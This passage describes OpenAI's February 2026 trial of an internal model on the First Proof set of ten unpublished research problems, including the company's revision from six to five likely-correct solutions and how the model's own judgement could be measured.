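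In an earlier and much smaller trial, in February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the company first thought six solutions were probably right and later reduced this to five. These were the company's verdicts, not the model's. To measure the model's own judgement, OpenAI would have to record which attempts the model considered complete before anyone else checked them, and publish how many of those were wrong.
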